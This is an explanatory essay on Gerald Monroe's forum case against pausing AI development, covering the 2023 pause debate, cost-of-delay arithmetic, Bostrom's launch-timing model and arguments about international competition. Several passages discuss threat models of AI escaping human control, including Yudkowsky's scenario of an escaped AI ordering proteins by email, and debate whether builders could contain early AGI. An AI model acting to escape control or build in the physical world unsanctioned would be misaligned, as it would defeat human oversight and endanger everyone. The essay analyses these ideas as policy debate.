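# Gerald Monroe's case against pausing AI development

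## Who Gerald Monroe is and what the pause debate was about

An AI pause is a fixed-term or open-ended halt to training AI systems more capable than a stated level. To train a model, a developer fits it to huge amounts of data using thousands of specialised chips. Most pause proposals target training because few organisations can afford it and governments could in principle find the chips. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. People who worried about AI then disagreed about the idea. Some wanted a pause of months, some wanted decades, and others thought any pause would make things worse.

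Gerald Monroe took the last view. Monroe comments on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, an older forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Monroe made the case in comments there rather than in essays or papers, usually replying to someone who wanted development to stop.

Monroe argues that developers should "engineer powerful and reliable AI immediately, as fast as feasible." In Monroe's view, people would die during a pause waiting for medicine that AI could speed up, whoever ignored the pause would benefit, and nobody could enforce it on governments with strong reasons to cheat. Reliability matters to this position because Monroe accepts that some AI systems may escape human control, and expects people to use well-tested systems to destroy them.

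### The letter, the call for a shutdown and the EA Forum debate

The open letter of March 2023 came from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) copied its text to the EA Forum on 29 March, in *FLI open letter*. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". They argued that labs were not planning for advanced AI carefully enough. About 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

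On 31 March the Future of Life Institute, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), described a narrower request than many readers had taken from the letter. Labs could continue other AI research, and companies could keep selling their existing systems. The institute also wrote of a pause "for 6 months", omitting the letter's "at least". Opponents had already focused on this small difference in wording. One commenter predicted that after six months the campaigners would still be unsure that AI was safe and would ask for six more.

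Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an article for *Time*, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs with no end date, and was willing to see governments bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He expected that if anybody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die soon afterwards. He argued that such a system would think vastly faster than people and would not stay inside its computers for long. Laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers send by email, so an AI with only an internet connection could start to build things in the physical world. Researchers would get no second attempt if the first one went wrong.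 Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

Monroe disputes the view of AI behind this proposal. Monroe argues that a model whose only output is text on a local screen can do nothing else, however general its abilities, so long as the text cannot trigger commands on the machine. In another comment Monroe objects that the whole argument for ruin "essentially rests on optimizations that may not be possible", meaning that an escaped AI would need to run on far less hardware than anyone had shown to be enough. The disagreement over pausing is largely about this, because a thirty-year delay looks worthwhile if one escaped system can kill everyone, but enormously wasteful if people can contain or outgun it. Monroe's comments on containment date from the time of GPT-4, which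 mostly answered questions in a text box. They are easier to believe of that model than of one that its owner has connected to email, payments and other software.

The EA Forum held its own debate in September 2023. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited eleven people, two of them anonymous, to write on whether anyone should campaign for a pause. The first three posts were scheduled for 16 September, with one more each day after that. The participants disagreed surprisingly widely, given that nearly all of them thought AI was dangerous.

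Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, made the sharpest attack on a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose argued first that international regulation would very probably fail to stop the building of large models, so local pauses would have side effects without the benefit. Second, if regulation did succeed, the global authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. In the comments, Belrose gave rough personal estimates of a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny if a pause worked, and a 1 to 2 percent risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI (to make it pursue the goals its makers intend). These estimates strongly favor opposing a pause, but a reader who put the risk from AI at 20 percent and the risk of tyranny at 2 percent would reach the opposite conclusion.

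Belrose also argued that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that the years of theory before such models existed had produced little of use. Critics in the thread answered that training a chatbot to behave politely does not show that it has taken on its makers' goals. They added that one would expect the older theoretical work to have failed if the problem is very hard.

David Manheim, a policy researcher who wrote one of the opening posts, argued for international limits. He did not ask for an immediate pause, and he agreed that nobody could yet monitor or enforce one. He wanted governments to start tracking compute (the computing power that AI needs, in practice specialised chips), make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international regulator that could later restrict dangerous systems.

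Before the first post appeared, Monroe commented on the announcement of the debate, asking how a pause could even be possible when nuclear powers had agreed to limit their arsenals only after building enormous ones. Another commenter eventually asked what Monroe would do instead to reduce the risk of extinction, and Monroe answered with the sentence about building reliable AI "as fast as feasible". Monroe then argued at length with Manheim in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, again mostly about nuclear weapons. Monroe asked there what empirical evidence of an existential threat policymakers had, and which benchmark showed it. In Monroe's view, the worry of many experts did not count because it was not a measurement of danger. Manheim thought developers should instead have to show that a system was safe, and he said that no known method came close to showing it.

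### Short, conditional and indefinite pauses

Belrose and Manheim disagreed partly about what "pause" meant. Manheim complained that *AI pause will likely backfire* attacked a straw man, a temporary measure by a few countries, when he had proposed a stop-gap on the way to stronger international rules. Belrose replied that a stop-gap is temporary by definition, and that calling a pause a stop-gap does not bring about an international agreement. This is a fair point about feasibility, but it does not show that Manheim's policy would have the same effects as the one Belrose had described. Negotiating a treaty before stopping anything does not hand the lead to countries outside it in the way that a halt by a few countries would.

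A short pause has a fixed end, like the six months proposed in the open letter. Critics said that labs needed longer than that to prepare their next large training run, so the pause might stop nothing. They also worried about a "compute overhang", in which chips keep improving during the pause and developers can jump to much larger models when it ends, instead of scaling up gradually and finding faults along the way.

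A conditional pause starts or ends when something happens. A leading lab might stop when tests show that its models have become dangerous, and use its lead over competitors to do safety work. A country might stop until it has a regulator able to inspect new models. In 2023 several companies adopted a mild version called responsible scaling policies, which are promises to hold back a model that reaches a certain level of danger until suitable protections are ready. In posts indexed on LessWrong's *AI Development Pause* page, one author called these policies "pauses done right", and another called them risk management done wrong.

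Nobody may know when the conditions for ending a pause have been met. Manheim's own proposal shows how a conditional pause can last a long time. He wanted rules that would allow powerful systems only if their makers had shown them to be safe, but he wrote in the same thread that proving safety was beyond what anyone currently thought feasible. Under such a rule, the most powerful systems would have to wait until somebody invented a way to prove safety, which could take three years or fifty.

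An indefinite pause has no fixed end date and may or may not become permanent. The halt Yudkowsky called for is the clearest example. Holly Elmore, who wrote for the debate and organised protests, said that most pause campaigners wanted a long pause, to last until safety research succeeds or good regulation exists, or simply to keep people alive if neither ever comes. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, warned in his contribution that a pause meant to be brief could become permanent. He cited precedents with different outcomes. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, which is still in force.

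Monroe's arguments are much stronger against the longer of these proposed pauses. If each pause delays the same medical advances by its full length, and the same number of people die each year, a six-month pause causes one sixtieth as many deaths as a thirty-year pause. A rival who ignores a six-month pause gains at most six months, and may gain less if the others were going to spend that time preparing anyway. Enforcement also gets harder as the years pass, because cheaper chips and better methods make the forbidden kind of training possible for more people.

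Monroe rarely distinguishes between the different pause proposals. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Monroe described a pause as a demand to "put the genie away", and Manheim objected that he meant a negotiated restriction on unsafe systems, not a permanent stop. Monroe's description is close to what Yudkowsky proposed, but far from what the open letter proposed, unless one adds the prediction that six months would turn into years. In another comment, Monroe concedes that pauses and multilateral agreements "can slow this down", and that the time they buy depends on how quickly AI benefits those who continue developing it. This claim is more careful than Monroe's flat statement that asking for pauses is not a realistic way to win.

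The proposals have since reached the US Congress. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI clearly better than the best people at most tasks, and to pause the development of advanced AI temporarily. An argument against one of these measures may not apply to the other. The post announcing the bill had 225 points when LessWrong listed it, among the highest scores on the page. An act of Congress binds only those within American jurisdiction, and Monroe had this situation in mind when he wrote that a one-sided halt would merely free the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to supply everybody else.

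### Monroe's forum record

Monroe's EA Forum profile shows 65 comments and a karma of −69. Karma is the sum of other users' votes for and against what a person has posted, with established users' votes counting more. Most people who comment regularly have positive karma. Monroe's score averages about minus one per comment, which could mean that readers mildly disliked most of the comments or strongly disliked a handful.

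The forum has a separate button for agreement and disagreement, so in theory readers downvote a comment for being unhelpful, whether or not they think it is true. In practice they probably don't separate the two so clearly. Monroe was telling an audience worried about AI, often bluntly, that its favourite remedy was a fantasy. One reader called Monroe's first comment under the debate announcement abrasive and arrogant, then withdrew the remark and admitted misreading most of the comment while tired. Scores on LessWrong, the neighbouring site, suggest that its audience leaned a similar way. Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown has 276 points there and a guest copy of Belrose's essay has 47, though Yudkowsky was also much better known.

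Manheim's response after the debate is the clearest sign that the votes are a poor guide to the arguments. He wrote that Monroe's comparison with nuclear weapons had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had previously argued. He still did not accept Monroe's claim that it would take a string of wildly improbable events, because he expected governments to want to preserve the status quo. Manheim was the ablest opponent in the thread and knew a good deal about this point, so his partial concession is better evidence than the karma, although it is not evidence about Monroe's other arguments.

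Monroe's comments can be hard to interpret or attribute. Monroe's profile shows them without dates or the remarks they answer, so when one begins "Sure" and another "Right", the reader has to guess what Monroe was agreeing to. Copies of forum threads also circulate without the commenters' names. Many people made similar points in 2023 about China, nuclear weapons and the harms of delay, so a similar argument or style is not enough to attribute an unsigned comment to Monroe.

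Accelerationism usually means the view that developers should build AI faster, or at least that nobody should slow them down on purpose. Monroe's proposal fits that definition, but the word does not appear in the comments on Monroe's profile, which contain arguments for speed, and Manheim does not use it of Monroe in their exchange. The word is also associated with effective accelerationism, a movement that grew up online in the same period, some of whose members welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. Monroe, by contrast, wants people to keep control of most of the world's computing hardware, to house the most powerful systems at known sites with their power supplies and network links recorded, and to isolate research on the largest models from outside networks.

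## Deaths from disease and aging as the cost of delay

Monroe compares building advanced AI to a bone marrow transplant. Such transplants have "terrible death rates, sometimes 66 percent", Monroe writes, but a patient who refuses one is certain to die. Patients can't know beforehand whether they will survive the transplant, so one who wants to live should take a one-in-three chance over none. In the analogy, the disease is ordinary mortality and the treatment is AI, which might cure aging or kill everyone at once. Monroe concedes that humanity "could in fact end up out of luck" but thinks it has to take the chance.

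This argument works much better for one dying person than for humanity. Everyone now alive will die without the treatment, but humanity will continue because people have children. A failed transplant also kills only the patient who agreed to it, whereas a failed AI could kill everybody, including those who would have refused.

A patient may also do better to wait. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of dying in the next year, and doctors expect to cut the transplant's death rate from 66 to 50 percent in that time. The patient's chance of survival is 34 percent with a transplant now and 45 percent with a transplant in a year (0.9 × 0.5). Monroe offers the patient only treatment or refusal, which resembles a choice between building AI now and never building it. A pause of a few years is more like waiting for the transplant to become safer.

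Monroe also needs an estimate of how dangerous the treatment is, and takes it from the history of technology. The estimate depends on the reference class, which is the group of past cases used to predict how a new case will turn out. Nobody has an AGI (an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) to test, so Monroe thinks nobody can know which narrow class it belongs to. Monroe agrees that self-replicating bioweapons do more harm than good, but thinks anyone who puts AGI in a class with them is relying on information they don't have. Monroe concludes that the rational choice is the broadest class, "all technology", which has the most examples and a good record overall.

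That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI. But the record could never have included an extinction, because nobody would have survived to keep it. A good average can also hide a few terrible cases, and people judge nuclear weapons and bicycles differently because they know how each one works. Monroe also treats AI as a special case when explaining why countries will not give it up, writing that "AI is different" from technologies that people have left alone because it pays off so quickly. If its profits justify treating AI as a special case, so does evidence about how AI systems behave, and researchers have far more of it now than they had in 2023.

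### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Monroe asked Zach Stein-Perlman how long medicine would take to find treatments for aging and dementia if AI development stopped, and described the current rate of progress as "close to zero". Monroe guessed that a world without aging is 50 to 100 years away with ASI and over 1,000 years away under a pause. One reason was that some procedures, such as replacing a whole body through a series of transplants, might be too dangerous for human surgeons to perform, just as humans cannot fly some aircraft without automation.

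Monroe gave no calculation for either figure, and the 1,000-year figure makes sense only if the pause never ends. By Monroe's numbers, a ten-year pause would put the cure 60 to 110 years away.

The simplest version of the calculation is also the most favorable to Monroe. It assumes that AI ends all death on the day developers launch it, unless it kills everyone. About 0.7 percent of the world's people, roughly 60 million, die each year. For people now alive, a one-year pause is therefore worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly 7 percent of them would die over ten years, so a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by nearly 7 points.

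Strictly, the required reduction in risk is a little smaller. If a share *d* of people die during the pause and the risk at the end of it is *p*, the pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by *d*(1 − *p*), because people whom a failed launch would have killed lose much less by waiting. With a remaining risk of 50 percent, a one-year pause needs to cut the risk by only 0.35 percentage points.

By this calculation, a long pause looks very bad if the risk is 1 to 2 percent, as Nora Belrose estimates, because even eliminating that risk would justify less than three years of delay. If the risk is 20 percent and ten years of work would halve it, a ten-year pause would gain 10 percentage points and lose about 6 to deaths from disease and aging.

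Many of the people who disagree with Monroe accept this arithmetic but expect a pause to reduce the risk by more. In one forum exchange, a defender of the cost-of-delay argument supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2 percent risk, and compared that one-point reduction with 680 million deaths, about 8 percent of the world's population. The other commenter agreed that, if future lives counted for nothing, a pause would not be worthwhile unless it reduced the risk by at least about one point a year, but expected a notably larger reduction. Elsewhere, a commenter guessed that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. Counting only people now alive, such a pause would on average save more lives than would be lost to the delay if the risk starts above about 7 percent.

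A person's risk of dying during a pause can differ greatly from the average. On 2019 figures, a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before he is 45, so he could accept a twenty-year pause for a fairly modest cut in the risk from AI. Someone with terminal cancer would probably die before even a two-year pause ended.

If the cure comes fifty years after launch, as Monroe's own dates have it, the 60 million people who die during a one-year pause would have died without it anyway. Someone who is 40 at launch would be 90 when the cure arrived. Most of today's adults would die before then with or without a pause. For them, an early launch brings the risk of extinction without the cure, though they might get lesser treatments along the way.

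The people who lose from a one-year pause are those who would die in the extra year before the cure arrives, and most of them are young now. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within about a century, so on average about 1 percent of them die each year. If every death counts equally and the cure is fifty years away, a one-year pause still has to cut the risk by about one percentage point. If the cure is a hundred years away, hardly anyone now alive will be left to save, so the required reduction is almost zero. At that end of Monroe's range, nearly all the people a faster cure would save have not been born yet.

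Some commenters deny that delay is a harm. One argued that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed the patients, while a factory whose pollution gives people cancer has. The reply was that a government that forbids research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The answer affects who is to blame, but the same people die either way. The distinction also does little to support Monroe's side, because a company that launches an AI with a real chance of killing everyone resembles the factory more than the retired scientist.

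Medicine offers a precedent for accepting some of these deaths. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, an EA Forum post, pointed out that the ethical rules for drug trials already make treatments arrive a few years too late for some patients. Few people want to abolish drug trials for that reason. The comparison mainly supports delays that researchers use to learn whether something is safe.

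### Whether future generations count

Monroe ended the comment to Stein-Perlman by asking how much someone who might exist in 1,000 years is worth if a person alive today is worth 1.0. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known answer in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He accepted that slow technological progress means large losses, especially for people now alive. But if humanity survives, it could settle other galaxies and last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, could accept a delay of over ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. In the calculation that counts only people now alive, the same cut would justify a delay of about seventeen months.

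People who reject Bostrom's conclusion often hold a person-affecting view, on which an act should be judged only by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the trillions who would never be born add nothing to the loss.

Barnett defended the cost-of-delay argument partly by attacking "Astronomical Waste". He listed four assumptions behind it: that twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good, that replacing everyone alive with different people is no great loss, that a civilization that starts expanding a million years late is as valuable as one that starts now, and that people should not discount the future. He found the third particularly weak, arguing that if human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too.

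This is a good objection to waiting a million years, but not to waiting ten. Even someone who values the far future a thousand times less than Bostrom did would accept ten thousand years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Only someone who gives future people almost no weight, or discounts the future steadily every year, would limit the acceptable delay to months or years.

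Barnett's case also depends on his view that waiting adds little safety. He expected AI systems to behave ethically if companies put enough effort into training them to, and expected the benefits of extra research time to shrink as a pause went on. Monroe is much less cautious than Barnett, who was writing about indefinite pauses and said he was "quite uncertain" about the drawbacks and benefits of a brief one.

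### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom later worked out what follows if only existing people count. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. This is nearly Monroe's analogy, except that Bostrom's patient can also wait for a more skillful surgeon.

The paper begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies, so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33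 percent. The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy and the assumption that the only alternative is never having superintelligence.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. Some of Bostrom's results are below.

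| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if research works very fast.

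These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at 2.5 percent a year. That gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it is more than three times the current death rate, since most people are young and will die later. With 0.7 percent in the same formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year increases from eight months to about twelve years. It is still nearly nine years if the death rate rises to 1 percent as today's population ages.

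Bostrom's fuller versions are less sensitive to the death rate before launch. In them, he assumes that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, that people care less about the distant future, and that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He also assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. When he cut the death rate before launch to almost nothing under these assumptions, the best pauses became only moderately longer.

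In one of these scenarios, AGI is five years away. The best pause after it arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Monroe would agree with the first half, but the second half means pausing when Monroe expects competitors to be racing hardest.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong criticism in the LessWrong comments. One reader said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The reader added that existing people do care whether humanity has a future, so leaving that out misdescribes their interests. Bostrom answered that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one, and that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations.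 The reader seems right about existing people's interests, since a government can neglect people in the year 2500 and still regard the end of humanity as much worse than eight billion separate deaths.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objected that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also guesses that most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing what risk most people would accept. Bostrom's model implies that Häggström, at 58, should be more impatient than most people.

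### How far AI speeds up medicine

All these estimates depend on when AI would start curing diseases. Its clearest success so far is in predicting the structure of proteins, for which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a LessWrong post, says that finding a structure used to take an entire PhD and now takes about a minute of computing. In 2025 Hassabis said that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so". If he is right, Monroe's guess of 50 to 100 years is far too pessimistic, and the argument from deaths is stronger than Monroe made it. But this is a forecast from someone who runs an AI company, and knowing a protein's structure is an early step in making a drug.

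Later steps are much harder to speed up. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI would not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. AI can help choose better drugs to test and find suitable volunteers sooner, but it cannot reveal within one year side effects that take five years to appear. Treatments for aging are especially slow to test, since showing directly that a drug adds ten years to people's lives takes at least ten years. Regulators could accept earlier signs, such as blood tests, but they would make more mistakes.

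If trials take a fixed length of time, a one-year pause still delays the cure by a year, so it does no less harm to the people still alive when the cure arrives. The trials also add their own delay, so fewer of the people who are old or sick today would live to get the cure even without a pause.

Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait fifty years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than they would in ten years at present death rates. Several commenters complained that he never estimates how likely this is. Monroe does, in effect, by assuming almost no medical progress without AI, and the 1,000-year figure depends entirely on that guess.

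A pause on training more capable models, like the one in the open letter, would leave existing models in use, so biologists could go on using AI to study proteins and design drugs. The pause would delay only the extra progress that better models would bring.

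## Why Monroe expects competition to defeat a pause

A country that keeps training new models while others pause makes progress that the others give up. Monroe expects this advantage to grow until pausing is too risky for any country. Monroe was answering a commenter who hoped that moral disgust, which leads nearly every society to condemn murder, could also turn people against reckless AI development. Monroe replied that some societies have far more murder than others, and that in some places the police take small bribes and barely investigate when gang members kill each other.

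Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, argued for stigmatizing AI development in the comments on West's *Debate series* (2023). He thought a pause campaign could work mainly by changing what the public, politicians and people in the industry find acceptable, and that critics who called a pause impractical "may be missing the point". Monroe answers this kind of hope by arguing that acting on disgust at AI costs money.

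### How profits would wear down scruples

Monroe starts from the claim that AI returns more than 100 percent a year to whoever pays for it. A society with less disgust toward AI therefore grows richer, spends its profits on more chips and research, and owns a growing share of the world's assets. Other societies have to drop some of their scruples to compete. Monroe expects this to continue "like a ratchet" until the scruples are gone.

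Monroe compares these societies to companies. Sears failed to modernize its logistics, so delivering goods eventually cost it more than customers would pay. But a retailer in that position goes bankrupt, while a country that grows more slowly than its neighbors only loses influence, often gradually. If two economies start out equal and grow at 3 and 4 percent a year, the faster one has 57 percent of their combined output after thirty years. If the faster one grows at 10 percent instead, it has 66 percent after ten years and 88 percent after thirty. A six-month pause would hardly change a country's share, but a pause lasting decades could greatly reduce it if AI raised growth that much.

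Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Governments would collect more tax if they all kept their rates high, but a country that cuts its rate attracts money from the rest, so tax havens persist. Barnett expects the temptation to break an AI pause to be much greater. One commenter objected that dictators want to stay in power and would not risk losing it to a superintelligence. Barnett answered that countries keep burning fossil fuels even though they acknowledge the risks, and that one country successfully breaking the agreement for its own gain would be enough to defeat a pause.

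### Monroe's figures and OpenAI's accounts

Monroe bases the 100 percent figure on OpenAI's finances. Monroe puts the training cost of its model at $68 million and its revenue at about $1 billion a month, and assumes that 10 percent of the revenue is left after paying for compute. That makes a profit of $1.2 billion a year, or a return of about 1,760 percent. But Monroe wrote only "over 100 percent", so "a month" was probably a slip for "a year". Revenue of $1 billion a year would give a return of 147 percent.

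The estimate of $1 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI was about right. The Information, a technology news site, reported in August 2023 that the company was taking in more than $80 million a month. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that spring that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. With these figures and Monroe's margin, the return is roughly 100 percent.

Even this calculation is too generous. The cost of training leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. Models also go out of date quickly, and one that costs $100 million and earns $100 million before it needs replacing has only broken even. Monroe assumed the 10 percent margin, and OpenAI was losing money. Its existing models may still have been profitable, because the company was also spending money to develop the next ones.

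Without profits, AI companies can't fund the ratchet themselves. They have to buy more chips with money from investors, who expect profits later and may change their minds. A pause that applied to every company might even improve their finances for a while, since they could sell their existing models without paying to train larger ones.

Monroe's argument is about societies, though, and a society can gain from AI while its AI companies lose money. OpenAI's customers presumably expect its models to be worth at least what they pay. But much of this gain comes from using AI rather than training it, and most countries already use models trained elsewhere. A country that gave up training could still buy access from abroad, although it might not want to depend on a rival.

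### Chips for countries outside the agreement

Monroe adds that a one-sided agreement would "just free tsmc up" to make AI chips for countries that had not signed. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. If American companies stopped buying them, other customers could buy them instead, probably at lower prices.

This is a good objection to a pause by one country, but few campaigners want that. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that people misunderstand this. He quoted PauseAI, the largest activist group, as asking for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the 2023 debate, described plans to ban exports of high-performance chips to governments that refused to take part.

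The United States already restricts chip sales to China, with mixed results. *Our AI Race with China* (Rosen, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in April at which one witness called for rigorous enforcement of the ban. Chinese labs have partly avoided it by using Nvidia chips in data centers overseas.

So TSMC might not be free to supply everybody else. But the American government restricts chip sales in order to stay ahead, and nobody has tested whether its allies would keep refusing to sell chips during a pause, when American companies would also be buying fewer.

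### War and the atomic bomb

Monroe's military argument does not depend on AI making a profit. Monroe writes that if whoever wins the race "owns the planet", then "spending and effort should be proportional." In the comments on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Monroe describes one way the race could end, in which the first country to build an AGI uses it to mass-produce missile defenses and bunkers, then bombs every chip factory except its own.

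Monroe doubts that any norm could survive such an incentive. In the same thread Monroe pointed out that armies bury mines and fire shells at people they can't see, and elsewhere mentioned the flamethrowers and gas of the First World War. Gas is a poor example, because armies in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of it but hardly used it on the battlefield, largely for fear of retaliation. Mines are a better example, because in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which more than 160 countries had joined.

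Monroe also argued that if the United States had decided in 1943 that atomic bombs were too destructive to build, the Soviet Union would presumably have used the secrets it had stolen and "eventually" built its own, leaving Washington under threat. The history in *Are you really in a race?* suggests that this could have taken a long time. The American program may have brought the bomb forward by about a decade, and the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because its spies had learned so much from that program. Those spies would have had much less to steal if the program had stopped in 1943.

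The United States did win that race, and for four years nobody else had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless the Soviet Union accepted a world government, but it never used its monopoly that way. The winner of an AI race would own the planet only if AI gave it a much larger advantage than the bomb gave the United States.

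### Technologies that countries held back

Monroe thinks countries have left genetic engineering and nuclear power largely unused because the gains are small and far in the future, and even a small mistake turns them into a loss. An unsigned comment in the debate thread applies this reasoning to editing human embryos for intelligence. Any benefit would take 20 or 30 years to appear, while an undetected error could leave a person with lifelong disabilities that cost millions to treat. Monroe thinks AI is different because its gains are immediate.

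Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies resisted, is less sure that AI is so different. Someone in 1978 would have been astonished to learn that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. Regulators tightened the rules until new plants were uneconomic, and this seems to have slowed research in other countries too. Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters don't usually move abroad when regulation crushes them. If that is true of AI, a pause in the leading country would slow everyone down. His other examples include geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Most of the global pauses he found lasted about 50 years.

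Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected examples of strategically valuable technologies that states abandoned or never built. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is because they forget technologies that nobody built, or assume those technologies could never have worked.

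Many of these cases still fit Monroe's explanation. A country whose ally has nuclear weapons gains less by building its own, and a 10-gigaton bomb adds little to an arsenal that can already destroy any city. Maas himself thinks that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had uncertain value and produced nothing profitable along the way, and that AI mostly lacks these features. Heninger answered that policymakers don't know AI will be valuable, only that somebody is telling them so. But OpenAI's customers were already paying it about a billion dollars a year in 2023, so policymakers could see some of that value.

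The second half of Monroe's explanation fits his argument less well. If countries avoid technologies in which a small mistake wipes out the benefits, they should also avoid AI if a mistake could kill everyone.

### Whether anyone can win the race

A commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* replied to Barnett that a pause asks countries to refrain from "suicide-omnicide", which "should be much easier" than refraining from getting rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, likewise wants the major powers to halt what he calls the "suicide race". On this view a defector gains nothing, because the first country to build a superintelligence dies along with everyone else. The commenter added that if a country did get rich from AI without ending the world, it would have basically solved the problem of control, and nobody would need the pause anymore.

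The last point is too hasty, because a country can earn a lot from AI systems it controls and then build a stronger one that it can't. Its earlier success would also make its leaders more confident about building the stronger system.

Monroe thinks the builders would keep control. In the comment about mines and shells, Monroe called the fear that early AGI would escape or betray its makers "science fiction", because engineers can build a system that exists "only a moment at a time" and has no opportunity to plot. A reader answered that this would solve the alignment problem if true, and asked why Monroe hadn't published the details. The central disagreement was the same in an unsigned exchange under the LessWrong post *Nukes have x-risk but humans couldn't help but build them*. One participant expected an arms race to build superintelligent tools that keep no memory between tasks, and thought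 the other expected systems that understand their situation and coordinate with each other.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the first country to build a very powerful AI could control it. Each country has a strong reason to build it first if that control is possible, but a strong reason to stop, and to stop the others, if it isn't.

Governments would have to act before they knew which was true. Suppose a government thinks that losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, and expects its rivals to keep the pause. It would expect to gain from building AI if it put the chance of losing control below 50 percent. If it thought losing control would be ten times as bad, the limit would be about 9 percent. A government that expects its rivals to build AI anyway might accept a higher risk, because holding back would no longer avoid the danger. Countries that underestimate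 the risk could therefore join the race even if it would destroy them.

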